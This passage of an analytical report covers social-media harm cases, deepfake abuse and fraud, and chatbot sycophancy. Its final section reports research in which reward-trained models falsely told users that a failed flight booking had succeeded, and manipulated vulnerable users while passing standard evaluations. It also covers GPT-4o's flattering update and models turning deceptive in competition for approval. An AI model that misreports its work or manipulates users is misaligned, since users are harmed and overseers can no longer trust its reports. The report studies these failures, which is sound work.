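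A much larger case, brought by a group of states against Meta, went to trial in Oakland in August and ended without a verdict. The states accused Meta of deliberately designing features that addict children and of hiding the danger. About a week later, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026). Other reports put the sum at up to $18 billion. Meta's 2025 revenue was $201 billion, so the $17 billion equals about a month's revenue. The company also agreed to limit children's daily use, stop notifications during school hours and restrict the display of "like" counts. The settlement was still subject to court approval when the California Attorney General announced it in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). It did not affect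 thousands of suits by individuals and school districts, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns for stricter rules, noted in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026).

The Los Angeles verdict concerned one person, and a settlement does not establish that the accusations were true. Neither separates the effect of ranking from the effects of notifications, endless scrolling or "like" counts. Researchers also still disagree about how much social media has contributed to depression among teenagers. But even if every accusation were true, Meta would have been seeking children's attention for advertising income, not trying to injure them. Advertising income is an ordinary incentive, which Meta would have pursued with what Critch and Russell call willful indifference.

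It is less clear whether the remedies change that incentive. The campaign group Center for Digital Democracy argues in *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) that holding young people's attention is the business model "working as intended". The settlement's limit on daily use somewhat reduces Meta's income, because Meta can show a child fewer ads. Within the limit, though, Meta still earns more from a feed that children find harder to leave.

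California has gone further by regulating ranking itself. Its law SB 976 bars platforms from giving minors feeds based on their past behaviour unless a parent consents. Meta, TikTok and YouTube argued that choosing what to show is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. On 5 August, Judge Edward Davila refused to block the main provisions, as Stanciuc reported in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (2026). He accepted that removing posts about self-harm expresses a value, but he called a personalised feed "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests. In his example, a platform promotes cat videos because software predicts the user will watch them, not because its directors think cats are good.

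He assumes that the company has no message of its own and only wants to keep people watching, so his reasoning closely fits the commercial explanation. It would fit less well if a platform's ranking also reflected its owner's politics, as X's might.

In September the state enacted a broader law, AB 1709, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bars platforms from offering addictive feeds, endless scrolling or autoplay to anyone under 16, even if a parent agrees. It still allows accounts without those features, according to The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had argued that the bill was so broad it would amount to a full ban on social media for teenagers, as Lecher reported in *California's new teen social media law challenged in court* (2026).

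*Google, Meta and TikTok sue California over law designed to protect children* (Ortutay, 2026) describes the arguments in the suits that each company filed on 4 November. TikTok compared its feed to the selections that bookstores and television networks make. Meta said it would have to remove features that keep teenagers' experiences suitable for their age, or cut thousands of them off from friends and family. Google said parents should decide. The companies also invoke Section 230, a federal law that shields them from liability for what other people post. That defence is in tension with the claim that a feed is the company's own speech, although a publisher can express itself by selecting other people's words.

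One advantage of AB 1709 over a settlement with a single company is that it covers all the competitors. If Meta alone gave teenagers a less compelling feed, some of them might move to TikTok, and Meta would lose income without protecting them. To the extent that this happens, the harm is structural, and the broader rule should work better.

### The verdict on foreign manipulation

After 2016, fear spread that foreign propagandists and hired data firms would use social media to change how people vote. This forecast was right about the act and the motive, at least for the Russian campaign, and many people might have seen the posts. But the best available study found no sign that the posts on Twitter changed votes, and nobody has shown that Cambridge Analytica's work did.

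The evidence of harm is better for the companies' own designs than for foreign manipulation. Twitter's ranking showed people angrier political posts than they would otherwise have seen, and posts that they valued less. A jury held Meta and YouTube responsible for injuring a young user. These harms came mainly from the pursuit of engagement, so this report's verdict for recommender systems is "wrong culprit".

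That verdict is better supported for feed content and product design than for political beliefs. The strongest evidence that a platform's usual ranking affects political beliefs is the experiment on X, where the motive is uncertain. Proof that Russian posts on Facebook had changed many votes could still make the verdict "mixed".

The early critics were right to blame the business model but less accurate about the harm. Gauthier and colleagues cite studies that found little evidence of filter bubbles on Google's search engine or YouTube, and the evidence that YouTube radicalises ordinary viewers is not much stronger. Harris's concern about attention has held up best, and it resembles the exploitation the states accused Meta of.

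## Deepfakes: political forgery, sexual images and fraud

In November 2017 a Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes" opened a forum for pornographic videos in which software had replaced the performers' faces with those of famous women. Reddit closed the forum three months later, but his username became the general word for realistic fake images, video and audio of real people. The public soon worried mainly that an enemy would use the same software to forge a recording of a politician and release it just before a vote.

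### The election forgery and the first count

The American law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) first circulated *Deep Fakes*, their influential forecast, in 2018. It described a promising method, the generative adversarial network, which trains two programs against each other. One produces images, the other tries to tell them from real ones, and the first improves by learning which of its fakes failed. Chesney and Citron expected the ability to make deepfakes to spread quickly because it requires know-how and data, which are much harder to lock away than plutonium.

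Chesney and Citron's argument about elections depends on timing. A forgery released the night before a vote can spread before the victim has time to disprove it, and nobody can take the vote back. In 2017 Russian operatives stole documents from Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign in France, altered some and published them. The operation failed, partly because the material was dull and came out early enough for people to check it. Chesney and Citron thought a shocking fake video might have done better, and that well-timed forgeries were "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later". They named states as likely culprits but expected many individuals and other groups to try it too.

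They also predicted sexual abuse. They expected most victims of fake sex videos to be women, and described a man who had made such a video of a girl from his high school, using about 380 photos from her social media accounts. But in their introduction, they treat pornography mainly as the technology's starting point, from which it would spread to other uses.

In September 2019 Deeptrace, a Dutch company that sold software for detecting fakes, published *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019). The company found 14,678 deepfake videos online, almost twice as many as seven months earlier, and classed 96% as non-consensual pornography. The four largest deepfake pornography sites had more than 134 million views. Everyone in the pornographic deepfakes the company analysed was female, and almost all were actresses or musicians.

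Deeptrace's finding that 96% of deepfake videos were pornographic appears to be based on which sites hosted them. Dedicated deepfake pornography sites held 13,254 of the videos and mainstream pornography sites held another 802, for a combined 95.8% of the total. Deeptrace counted only videos it could find from English-language sources, so it would have missed a clip that teenagers passed around a school or a political forgery in a private chat group. The count also doesn't measure how much harm the videos did. Still, even large gaps in the search would be unlikely to reverse a 24-to-1 ratio of pornographic videos to others.

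Some people had said from the start that the main victims would be women. Vice journalist Samantha Cole reported in January 2018 that people were making fake pornography with AI in large numbers. On the same day, another commentator tweeted that this was creepy, but that his first thought was how much worse "fake news" would get. Chesney and Citron cite both in a single footnote. In June, Cole published *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies*. The legal scholar Mary Anne Franks warned that the technology would let the world's worst misogynist do whatever he liked. Citron had already written a book on online harassment.

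These warnings received less attention than the political one. Ajder and colleagues wrote that much of the media coverage had focused on threats to democracy and on cyberattacks. They did not measure the coverage, but their judgement is more credible because they were also worried about politics and had a commercial interest in that worry. Cox, who reported on their count for Vice, wrote that political actors might adopt deepfakes later, but that people were still using them for their original purpose, harassing women.

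### Forgeries in real elections

More countries than usual held elections in 2024, and anyone could by then clone a voice for a few dollars. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases of AI use that the magazine WIRED had collected from that year's campaigns. They found no intention to deceive in 39 cases. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a cloned version to speak to voters. Another four cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 political deceptions worldwide.

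For each deceptive case, hiring a video editor or a voice actor to make something similar without AI would have cost an estimated few hundred dollars at most. In the United States, fact-checkers recorded seven times as many "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut video, as AI-generated fakes.

The best-known AI forgery of 2024 shows that the technology had become cheap but that this changed little. That January, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. According to PolitiFact, a New Orleans street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1. The political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and nobody repeated the scheme. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a human impersonator could have recorded the same message.

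They argue that the difficult part of misleading voters is reaching people who might believe the message. AI doesn't make that easier, and the people most willing to believe a political lie usually agree with it already. *Generative Propaganda* attributes the shortage of deceptive deepfakes more to creators' fear of lawsuits and lost reputation. If that is right, creators could become less restrained wherever the law doesn't punish such forgeries and a candidate's supporters don't mind them.

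More recent British evidence is harder to interpret. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) analysed 112 fact checks that the charity Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026. Politics featured in 71 (63%). The researchers judged that the claims in 46 (41%) had substantial potential to contribute to specific harms, such as riots, abuse, financial loss or damage to health. They saw little or no such potential in the other 66, most often because too few people had believed the claim.

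"Potential" here is a judgement based on a scoring model, not a record of injuries. The fact-checkers were certain of AI involvement in only 33 of the 112 cases. The 63% also can't be compared with Deeptrace's 96%, because Full Fact chooses claims that are worth checking in public. A fake nude of a schoolgirl makes no public claim, so a fact-checker has little reason to write about it.

In the United States, campaigns themselves became the most visible users of deepfakes. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found more than 220 advertisements containing AI-generated material. Most did not disclose this to viewers, according to *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) from Raw Story, a left-leaning news site. No federal rule governed the practice (Dale Leal, 2026, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms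 campaign*). *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes attack advertisements featuring defaced Bibles, expensive dinners and a board game with a "Death to America" card.

All these reports came out before the vote, so they can't show whether the advertisements changed it. The total also doesn't separate invented scenes that viewers would take for real from obvious cartoons. Foreign operatives were also still active. Ahmed (2026) recounts in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that in October OpenAI reported stopping an Iranian effort to place almost 100 fabricated news stories by seven imaginary reporters. But those operatives relied on written articles, whereas the AI-made attack advertisements came from domestic politicians and their allies.

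### The liar's dividend

Deepfakes can also help guilty people discredit real recordings, an advantage that Chesney and Citron named the "liar's dividend." When the public knows that recordings can be faked, a politician caught on tape can call the tape a deepfake, and some people will believe it.

If a politician would deny any damaging recording, genuine or fake, voters learn nothing from his denial and have to judge by how common they think fakes are. The denial will hardly help him if they think 2% of such recordings are fake, but if they think 40% are, many will give him the benefit of the doubt, even though the recording and his behaviour are the same.

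Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, examined a leaked recording of the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol discussing the 2018 revolution and other politicians. In July 2023 Ardol claimed that AI had produced the conversation, but the recording was genuine. Of 105 popular comments on his statement, 91% expressed distrust and only two accepted his explanation. Many commenters thought the conversation had too much local slang and too many overlapping voices for the AI of the time. Others mentioned his reputation.

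Mohamed also studied the response to a real deepfake, a recording in which the head of Sudan's army appeared to plan attacks on civilians. About ten of 106 commenters believed the post, so the forgery was believed slightly more often than the false denial. Two posts are too few to show how large the liar's dividend is, and people who comment on politics are not typical of the public. Ardol's excuse may also have failed partly because it came early, since better AI would make slang and overlapping voices weaker evidence that a recording is real. Ordinary people have no simple way to check. Ahmed reports that in tests by the Brennan Center, a policy institute, most popular chatbots could not recognise AI-generated images, including their own.

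The same doubt can hurt people who release genuine footage. In late 2018 Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, had been out of sight for months when his government published a video of his New Year's address. He looked strange, and opponents called the video a deepfake. A week later soldiers attempted a coup and cited his appearance in it. Forensic analysis found no sign of manipulation, and the government said he had suffered a stroke. The country already had many other reasons for unrest, so the video doesn't fully explain the coup attempt.

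A politician who falsely denies a genuine recording does not use AI, so he is not an attacker in the sense used here. He benefits from other people's forgeries and from warnings about them. Chesney and Citron recognized that this "liar's dividend" grows as the public learns more about deepfakes. Years of publicity about election forgeries may therefore have given liars a better excuse, while the forgeries remained fairly rare.

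### The business of fake nudes

In June 2019 an app called DeepNude offered to turn a photograph of any clothed woman into a fake nude. It took 30 seconds. It did not work on men because its makers had trained it only on pictures of women. The free version stamped a large watermark on each picture, and removing the watermark cost $50. After Cole wrote about the app, so many people tried to download it that the website crashed. The makers withdrew it, saying the world was not ready, but three weeks later they put the software up for sale and an anonymous buyer paid $30,000. Other people were already distributing copies, and two new services charged from $1 a photo to $20 a month.

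DeepNude was an early nudify app, and its successors make money in much the same way. A customer uploads a photo, sees a blurred or limited result, and pays for the full picture or a monthly subscription. Some sellers state their purpose openly. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, quotes a post that asked readers whether they had ever wanted to see "your neighbor or a girl you know without clothes".

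The sellers also depend on other companies' services. *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (Mantzarlis and Lakatos, 2025) reviewed 85 nudify websites for the publication Indicator. Amazon and Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or delivery for 62 of them, and visitors to 53 could sign in with a Google account. Some took card payments through companies such as Coinbase and PayPal, either directly or through an intermediary. Mantzarlis and Lakatos estimated that these websites together took in up to $36 million a year.

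Many victims are children. Mantzarlis and Lakatos cite a Save the Children survey in Spain in which one in five young people said someone had made a fake nude of them before they turned 18. The true share could be higher, because some victims never find out, or lower, because people with bad experiences may be more likely to respond.

Tech Transparency Project, which campaigns for stricter control of technology companies, searched the Apple and Google app stores using four accounts it had created for an imaginary 13-year-old boy (*How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids*, 2026). It downloaded the first 15 results for each search term and tested them on AI-generated photos of women who do not exist. It found 135 apps that could undress the women or put them into pornographic images or videos. According to the analytics firm AppMagic, these apps had 5.5 billion downloads and had earned $3.9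 billion.

The $3.9 billion appears to cover everything these apps earned, including money from people retouching holiday pictures, and the group does not say how much came from sexual images. The search terms included "AI photo editor", "AI video generator" and "face swap" as well as "nudify", so an app could qualify if it was able to make someone appear undressed, even if most customers used it for something else. The downloads average about 41 million per app, which suggests that the list includes popular general-purpose editors.

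Indicator's figure is an upper estimate of one year's income for websites that mainly sell fake nudes, while the app-store figure is a running total for apps with many uses. The ratio between them is therefore meaningless, and neither figure measures the value of the whole trade.

Apple and Google have a financial interest in sales of nudify apps, even though both ban them. They have long kept 15% to 30% of most payments made through their stores, so a $10 subscription would bring the store $1.50 to $3. They also sell ads in their search results, and the Tech Transparency Project found that both stores showed ads for nudify apps to its teenage accounts. The stores relied on developers to describe their own content for age ratings, so an app that produced pornography could be listed as suitable for children.

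Apple said that some developers add the forbidden feature after its reviewers have approved an app. Such developers deceive Apple too, which weakens the case for blaming the company. But campaigners found the apps with ordinary searches, and Apple could have done the same. Three days after the group asked for comment, Apple announced a ban on apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and stricter rules against hidden features. Google suspended apps and restricted some searches. Apple may have been preparing its rules already, but the timing suggests that publicity gave it a reason to act, which earning a commission from the apps had not.

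### Grok's eleven days

In late December 2025 the same practice reached the mainstream social network X, where Elon Musk announced that users could edit any image on the platform with one click using Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. From 29 December people used the feature in huge numbers, often to undress women in photographs. DW reported that Reuters had counted 102 requests in ten minutes to put people into bikinis.

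The most widely quoted estimate of Grok's sexualised images comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The centre, which campaigns against online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. AI software classed 12,995 (65%) as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in those 11 days. Staff checked by hand the 101 sexualised images in the sample that appeared to show children. That count implies about 23,000 such images in total.

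With a sample this large, chance alone would move the 65% by less than one percentage point, and would put the number of images of children between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. The centre's definition affects the figures much more. It covered realistic images of people in sexual positions or situations, images showing sexual fluids, and images of anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes. The count would therefore include both an image a man requested of himself in swimming trunks on a beach and an image in which a stranger had stripped a woman to a transparent bikini.

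The centre did not see the users' requests or the original pictures. It says it could not tell how many images were made without the consent of the people in them, or whether the originals were already sexualised. Some images might not have started from a photograph. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, nevertheless called all 3 million non-consensual.

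Other estimates of the share are lower, but the number of images is still very large. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53% of more than 20,000 images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women.

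The best evidence about consent comes from users' requests. The Guardian reported that a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts, nearly three-quarters of which asked for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. Users also coached one another on how to word their requests. The sample is small and may not be representative, so the same share should not be applied to the centre's total of 3 million images. But even if only a tenth of those images were made without consent, people would have made about 300,000 abusive images in 11 days.

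On 9 January X limited the feature to paying users. Requiring a paid account might discourage abuse, since the company has a card number that could help identify the customer, but the company also earns money from anyone who subscribes to abuse the feature. Futurism (2026) reported that subscribers could still undress people in images, and that a separate web version of Grok remained free. X added technical restrictions on 14 January.

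These did not end the problem. In June, dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still available on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). In September a Canadian child-protection organisation found that Grok was still producing banned content, as Hutchinson (2026), in *X continues to host CSAM content*, reported. ("CSAM" stands for child sexual abuse material.)

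Whether xAI wanted this kind of use is disputed. A lawsuit filed for a survivor of child abuse alleges that the company deliberately designed Grok to produce explicit material to increase engagement, according to Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026). No court has ruled on the claim. Musk denied knowing that Grok had ever produced naked images of minors (Robins-Early, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos*, 2026). Either an ordinary wish to attract users or Musk's personal dislike of restrictions could explain why xAI launched a one-click editor with weak safeguards. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million when preparing to sell shares to the public.

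### Fraud with borrowed faces and voices

Fraud is the easiest of the three harms to classify. Chesney and Citron expected blackmailers to threaten people with fake videos and other criminals to demand ransom for people they had never kidnapped. In 2019, Ajder and colleagues found someone selling custom voice cloning for $10 per 50 words.

Early in 2024 Hong Kong police described a much larger theft. An employee of the engineering firm Arup joined a video call on which everyone else was a deepfake of a colleague, including the chief financial officer. He transferred HK$200 million, about US$25 million, to the fraudsters.

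Better fakes help fraudsters more than propagandists. A fraudster needs to fool only one person who controls a bank account, and can choose that person in advance, whereas a propagandist has to reach thousands of voters, many of whom have made up their minds. Kapoor and Narayanan treat scams as a separate problem, but they note that a more sophisticated video could make a scam more convincing.

Total losses from deepfake fraud are hard to establish. A victim may never learn whether a caller used a cloned voice or was a good mimic, and one theft may involve a fake video, a stolen password and a bribed employee. Attributing the whole loss to the deepfake would overstate its role, but counting only cases where AI use was proven would miss many others.

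These criminals are attackers, but companies can make their work easier, as Meta allegedly did by running advertisements that its own software rated as probably fraudulent.

### Who is to blame

The popular forecast was that hostile states and political operatives would use forged recordings to decide elections. So far, it has been wrong about the main culprits. Campaigns and foreign operatives do use AI, but nobody has shown that a deepfake changed the result of a major election, whereas abusers and fraudsters have harmed large numbers of identifiable people. One convincing forgery in a close race could still change this assessment. Chesney and Citron were more accurate than the headlines, because their list of harms included sexual abuse, extortion and fraud.

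Unlike content farm owners, the people who caused most of this harm often meant to. A teenager who circulates a fake nude to humiliate a classmate is an attacker. A man who makes one for his own gratification may not want the woman to suffer, or even to know. But he still uses the software to do something he has every reason to think she would not consent to, so his conduct is misuse as defined earlier.

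A threat model that listed only such users would leave out the companies that made their behaviour easy.

| Product | What the user needed | Price |
|---|---|---|
| A custom video service, 2019 | 250 photos and a two-day wait | From $2.99 a video on the cheapest services |
| DeepNude, June 2019 | One photo and 30 seconds | $50 without the large watermark |
| Grok on X, December 2025 | One photo on X and one click | Free until 9 January |

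Cheap tools matter more for sexual abuse than for political forgery. Kapoor and Narayanan are right that a political campaign could always afford a few hundred dollars for a video editor. A 14-year-old who wants a fake sexual image of someone he knows usually can't, and he would have to tell the editor what the image was for. He also doesn't need to find an audience, as a propagandist does, because he is already in a group chat with the people whose opinion his victim cares about.

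Companies can reply that anyone determined to make sexual deepfakes will find another tool. The history of DeepNude supports this argument, since its makers withdrew the app within days and copies and imitations replaced it. To that extent, the harm does not depend on what any one company does.

Grok is evidence on the other side. On 29 December, xAI put an editing button beside every photograph on X, and according to The New York Times, sexualised images soon outnumbered those in the collections on other websites. Nothing suggests that huge numbers of X users became more hostile to women that day. Some of the surge was a passing craze, and some of the images were harmless, but many of the people who joined in would probably never have searched for a specialist website and paid to use it.

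The idea that attackers would be to blame for deepfakes was therefore partly right. Users intended the harm in most of the sexual abuse and all of the fraud, but firms that wanted subscriptions, commission or engagement decided how many people could act on that intent, and how quickly. The firms' share of the blame varies. The seller of a nudify app has little reason to be surprised by how customers use it, and xAI had six years of warnings about software that undresses women. A hosting company with millions of customers has a better excuse if nobody has sent it a list of the websites involved.

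## Chatbots trained to please their users

A chatbot can harm someone who asked only for honest advice by telling them what they want to hear. This tendency is called sycophancy. People who make sexual deepfakes ask for them, but sycophancy can cause harm without an attacker. How far the company is to blame depends on why chatbots flatter people.

### How approval turns into flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT. Engineers start with a model that predicts text and train it on examples of ideal answers. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

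People like some answers for reasons other than their quality. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to send his boss an angry resignation email tonight. One answer advises him to sleep on it, and scores 0.9 for quality and 0.6 for approval. Another tells him that his boss deserves it, and scores 0.6 for quality and 0.8 for approval. If approval makes up 40% of the total score, the honest answer wins by 0.78 to 0.68. The flattering answer wins once approval makes up more than 60%, and at 70% it wins by 0.74 to 0.69. Over many such conversations, the model becomes more agreeable, although no engineer told it to flatter anyone.

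*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why user approval is a poor guide for training chatbots. Users may enjoy having their opinions confirmed, they usually rate advice before they have experienced its consequences, and they can't see everything the chatbot did. Users' messages also often reveal what would please them, whereas the model usually has no information about the reviewers whom companies pay to rate answers.

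### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI explained in a longer account on 2 May that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. The update also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

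OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone. Staff had discussed the risk for some time without creating a launch test for it. The company trusted the users' approval over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

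By Sunday 27 April, early use and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The commentary *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who thought any training on thumbs-up data was risky because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong.

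These accounts come from the company itself, which had an interest in describing the episode as an engineering mistake. But it also admitted overruling its testers, which reflects badly on it.

### Training models to win approval

Williams and colleagues had already tested a more extreme version of this training. They repeatedly retrained a small, safety-trained open model from Meta on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, a user asked for help booking a flight and the booking software failed. The simulated users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded.

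In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. The researchers arranged for only 2% of users to reward encouragement, and described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else ordinary advice. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. Reading transcripts at random might not have helped much either, since a reader of 50 conversations would have a 36% chance (0.98^50) of seeing none from the vulnerable users.

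The remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to discard harmful conversations stopped the false booking confirmations, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of travelling. Williams and colleagues ran their experiments without real users and chose settings in which bad answers earned approval. Their results show that this training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in commercial products.

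*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied AI models competing for an audience. Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. Twenty simulated people compared two versions of each text and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models to write more like the winning versions and, in the method shown below, to predict what the audience had thought. They instructed the models to stay truthful, and used another AI model to check texts written before and after training for falsehoods.

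| Model and task | Contests won against the untrained version | Texts with false claims, before | Texts with false claims, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

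El and Zou's summary reports a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's rise from about 17 false posts per 1,000 to 48. It also reports a 6.3% increase in "sales" alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs, and "sales" are comparisons won, not actual sales. In the first row of the table, the 14% rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches per 1,000. Real people preferred that model's pitches to the originals in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

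False claims became more common in five of the six rows, though nobody had asked for them. But Llama's social media posts won more contests while becoming more accurate, and Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate for almost no gain. Competition for approval can therefore reward falsehood, but doesn't always.

### What flattery does to people

The best-known experiments with human users appeared in *Science* in March 2026. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had ruled against the poster in all 2,000 cases, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them on average.

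The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their conduct or disapproved of it. On a seven-point scale, people with the endorsing chatbot felt about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again. But some of the difference may come from the other chatbot's criticism. Cheng and colleagues found it hard to design a neutral version, because people often took neutral replies as approval.

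*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, most of whom discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day. Those with a sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those with a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they didn't spend less time with other people.

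*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports the broadest experiment of 2026, which also compared a chatbot with no chatbot. Each of 1,510 Americans made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to invest or how much money to give a stranger. After participants said which way they were leaning on a decision, the researchers randomly assigned them to no chat, a chat of up to four minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or one with a chatbot told to make them feel confident in their leaning.

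Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Its advice still brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of 249 experts had expected such advice to push them further apart. People apparently learned something useful from the 38% of considerations that didn't support their leaning, and from facts they had missed. The more sycophantic chatbot removed most of this effect, leaving people roughly where they would have been without advice.

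So the extra flattery did harm mainly by making a useful adviser less useful. The experiment didn't cover personal quarrels, so the result is less reassuring about marriage advice than about investment advice. An average over 1,510 people could also hide severe harm to a few of them, and the lawsuits against chatbot companies concern such harm.

### The lawsuits over suicides

In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy filed Raine v. OpenAI in a San Francisco court. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI designed it to make users emotionally dependent. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT repeatedly urged him to seek help. The boy died about two weeks before the April update, and his family blames the earlier version of GPT-4o.

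An older case, Garcia v. Character Technologies, concerns a 14-year-old in Florida who died after becoming attached to a character on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional personalities. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of his mother's claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. The ruling did not establish that the app caused his death, because a judge deciding whether claims can proceed assumes the allegations are true and asks only whether the law would offer a remedy.

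No trial will decide the question in that case. Character.AI settled with families, and the courts dismissed the settled cases in October 2026, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), an app maker's page that tracks the court record. The company declared bankruptcy the same month (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). The radio station Talk 650 KSTE (2026) reported in *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* that Disney had agreed to pay that sum for some of what the company owned.

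OpenAI faces a growing number of lawsuits. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). Florida has also sued, and other states did so on 14 October. Two days later Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

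Moen reports that, as of 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. The plaintiffs' accounts of what the chatbots wrote may well prove accurate, since the conversations leave transcripts. It is harder to show that a person would have lived if the chatbot had answered differently, especially if they were already ill or in distress.

### Is commerce the cause?

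One explanation is that flattery is profitable. People talk longer to a chatbot they enjoy, much as they keep scrolling through an engagement-ranked feed, and the company gains subscribers or can show more advertisements. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers therefore have little incentive to reduce sycophancy. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three chatbots, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one rather than the neutral or challenging one. They chose it because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them, not because its advice was better.

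The rival explanation is that sycophancy is a technical flaw that companies want to remove because it damages trust. OpenAI withdrew its update within days. ChatGPT carried no advertisements in April 2025, and a subscriber who uses it heavily pays no more than one who rarely does, but costs the company more to serve. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that many ChatGPT users considered flattery irritating and thought it made the chatbot less credible, although others described becoming dependent on its praise.

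Conlon and Schwardmann tested the commercial explanation by sending the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. If competition rewarded ever more flattery, newer models should flatter more, but they found no significant trend since 2024. Participants in the experiment also found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that last difference could be due to chance.

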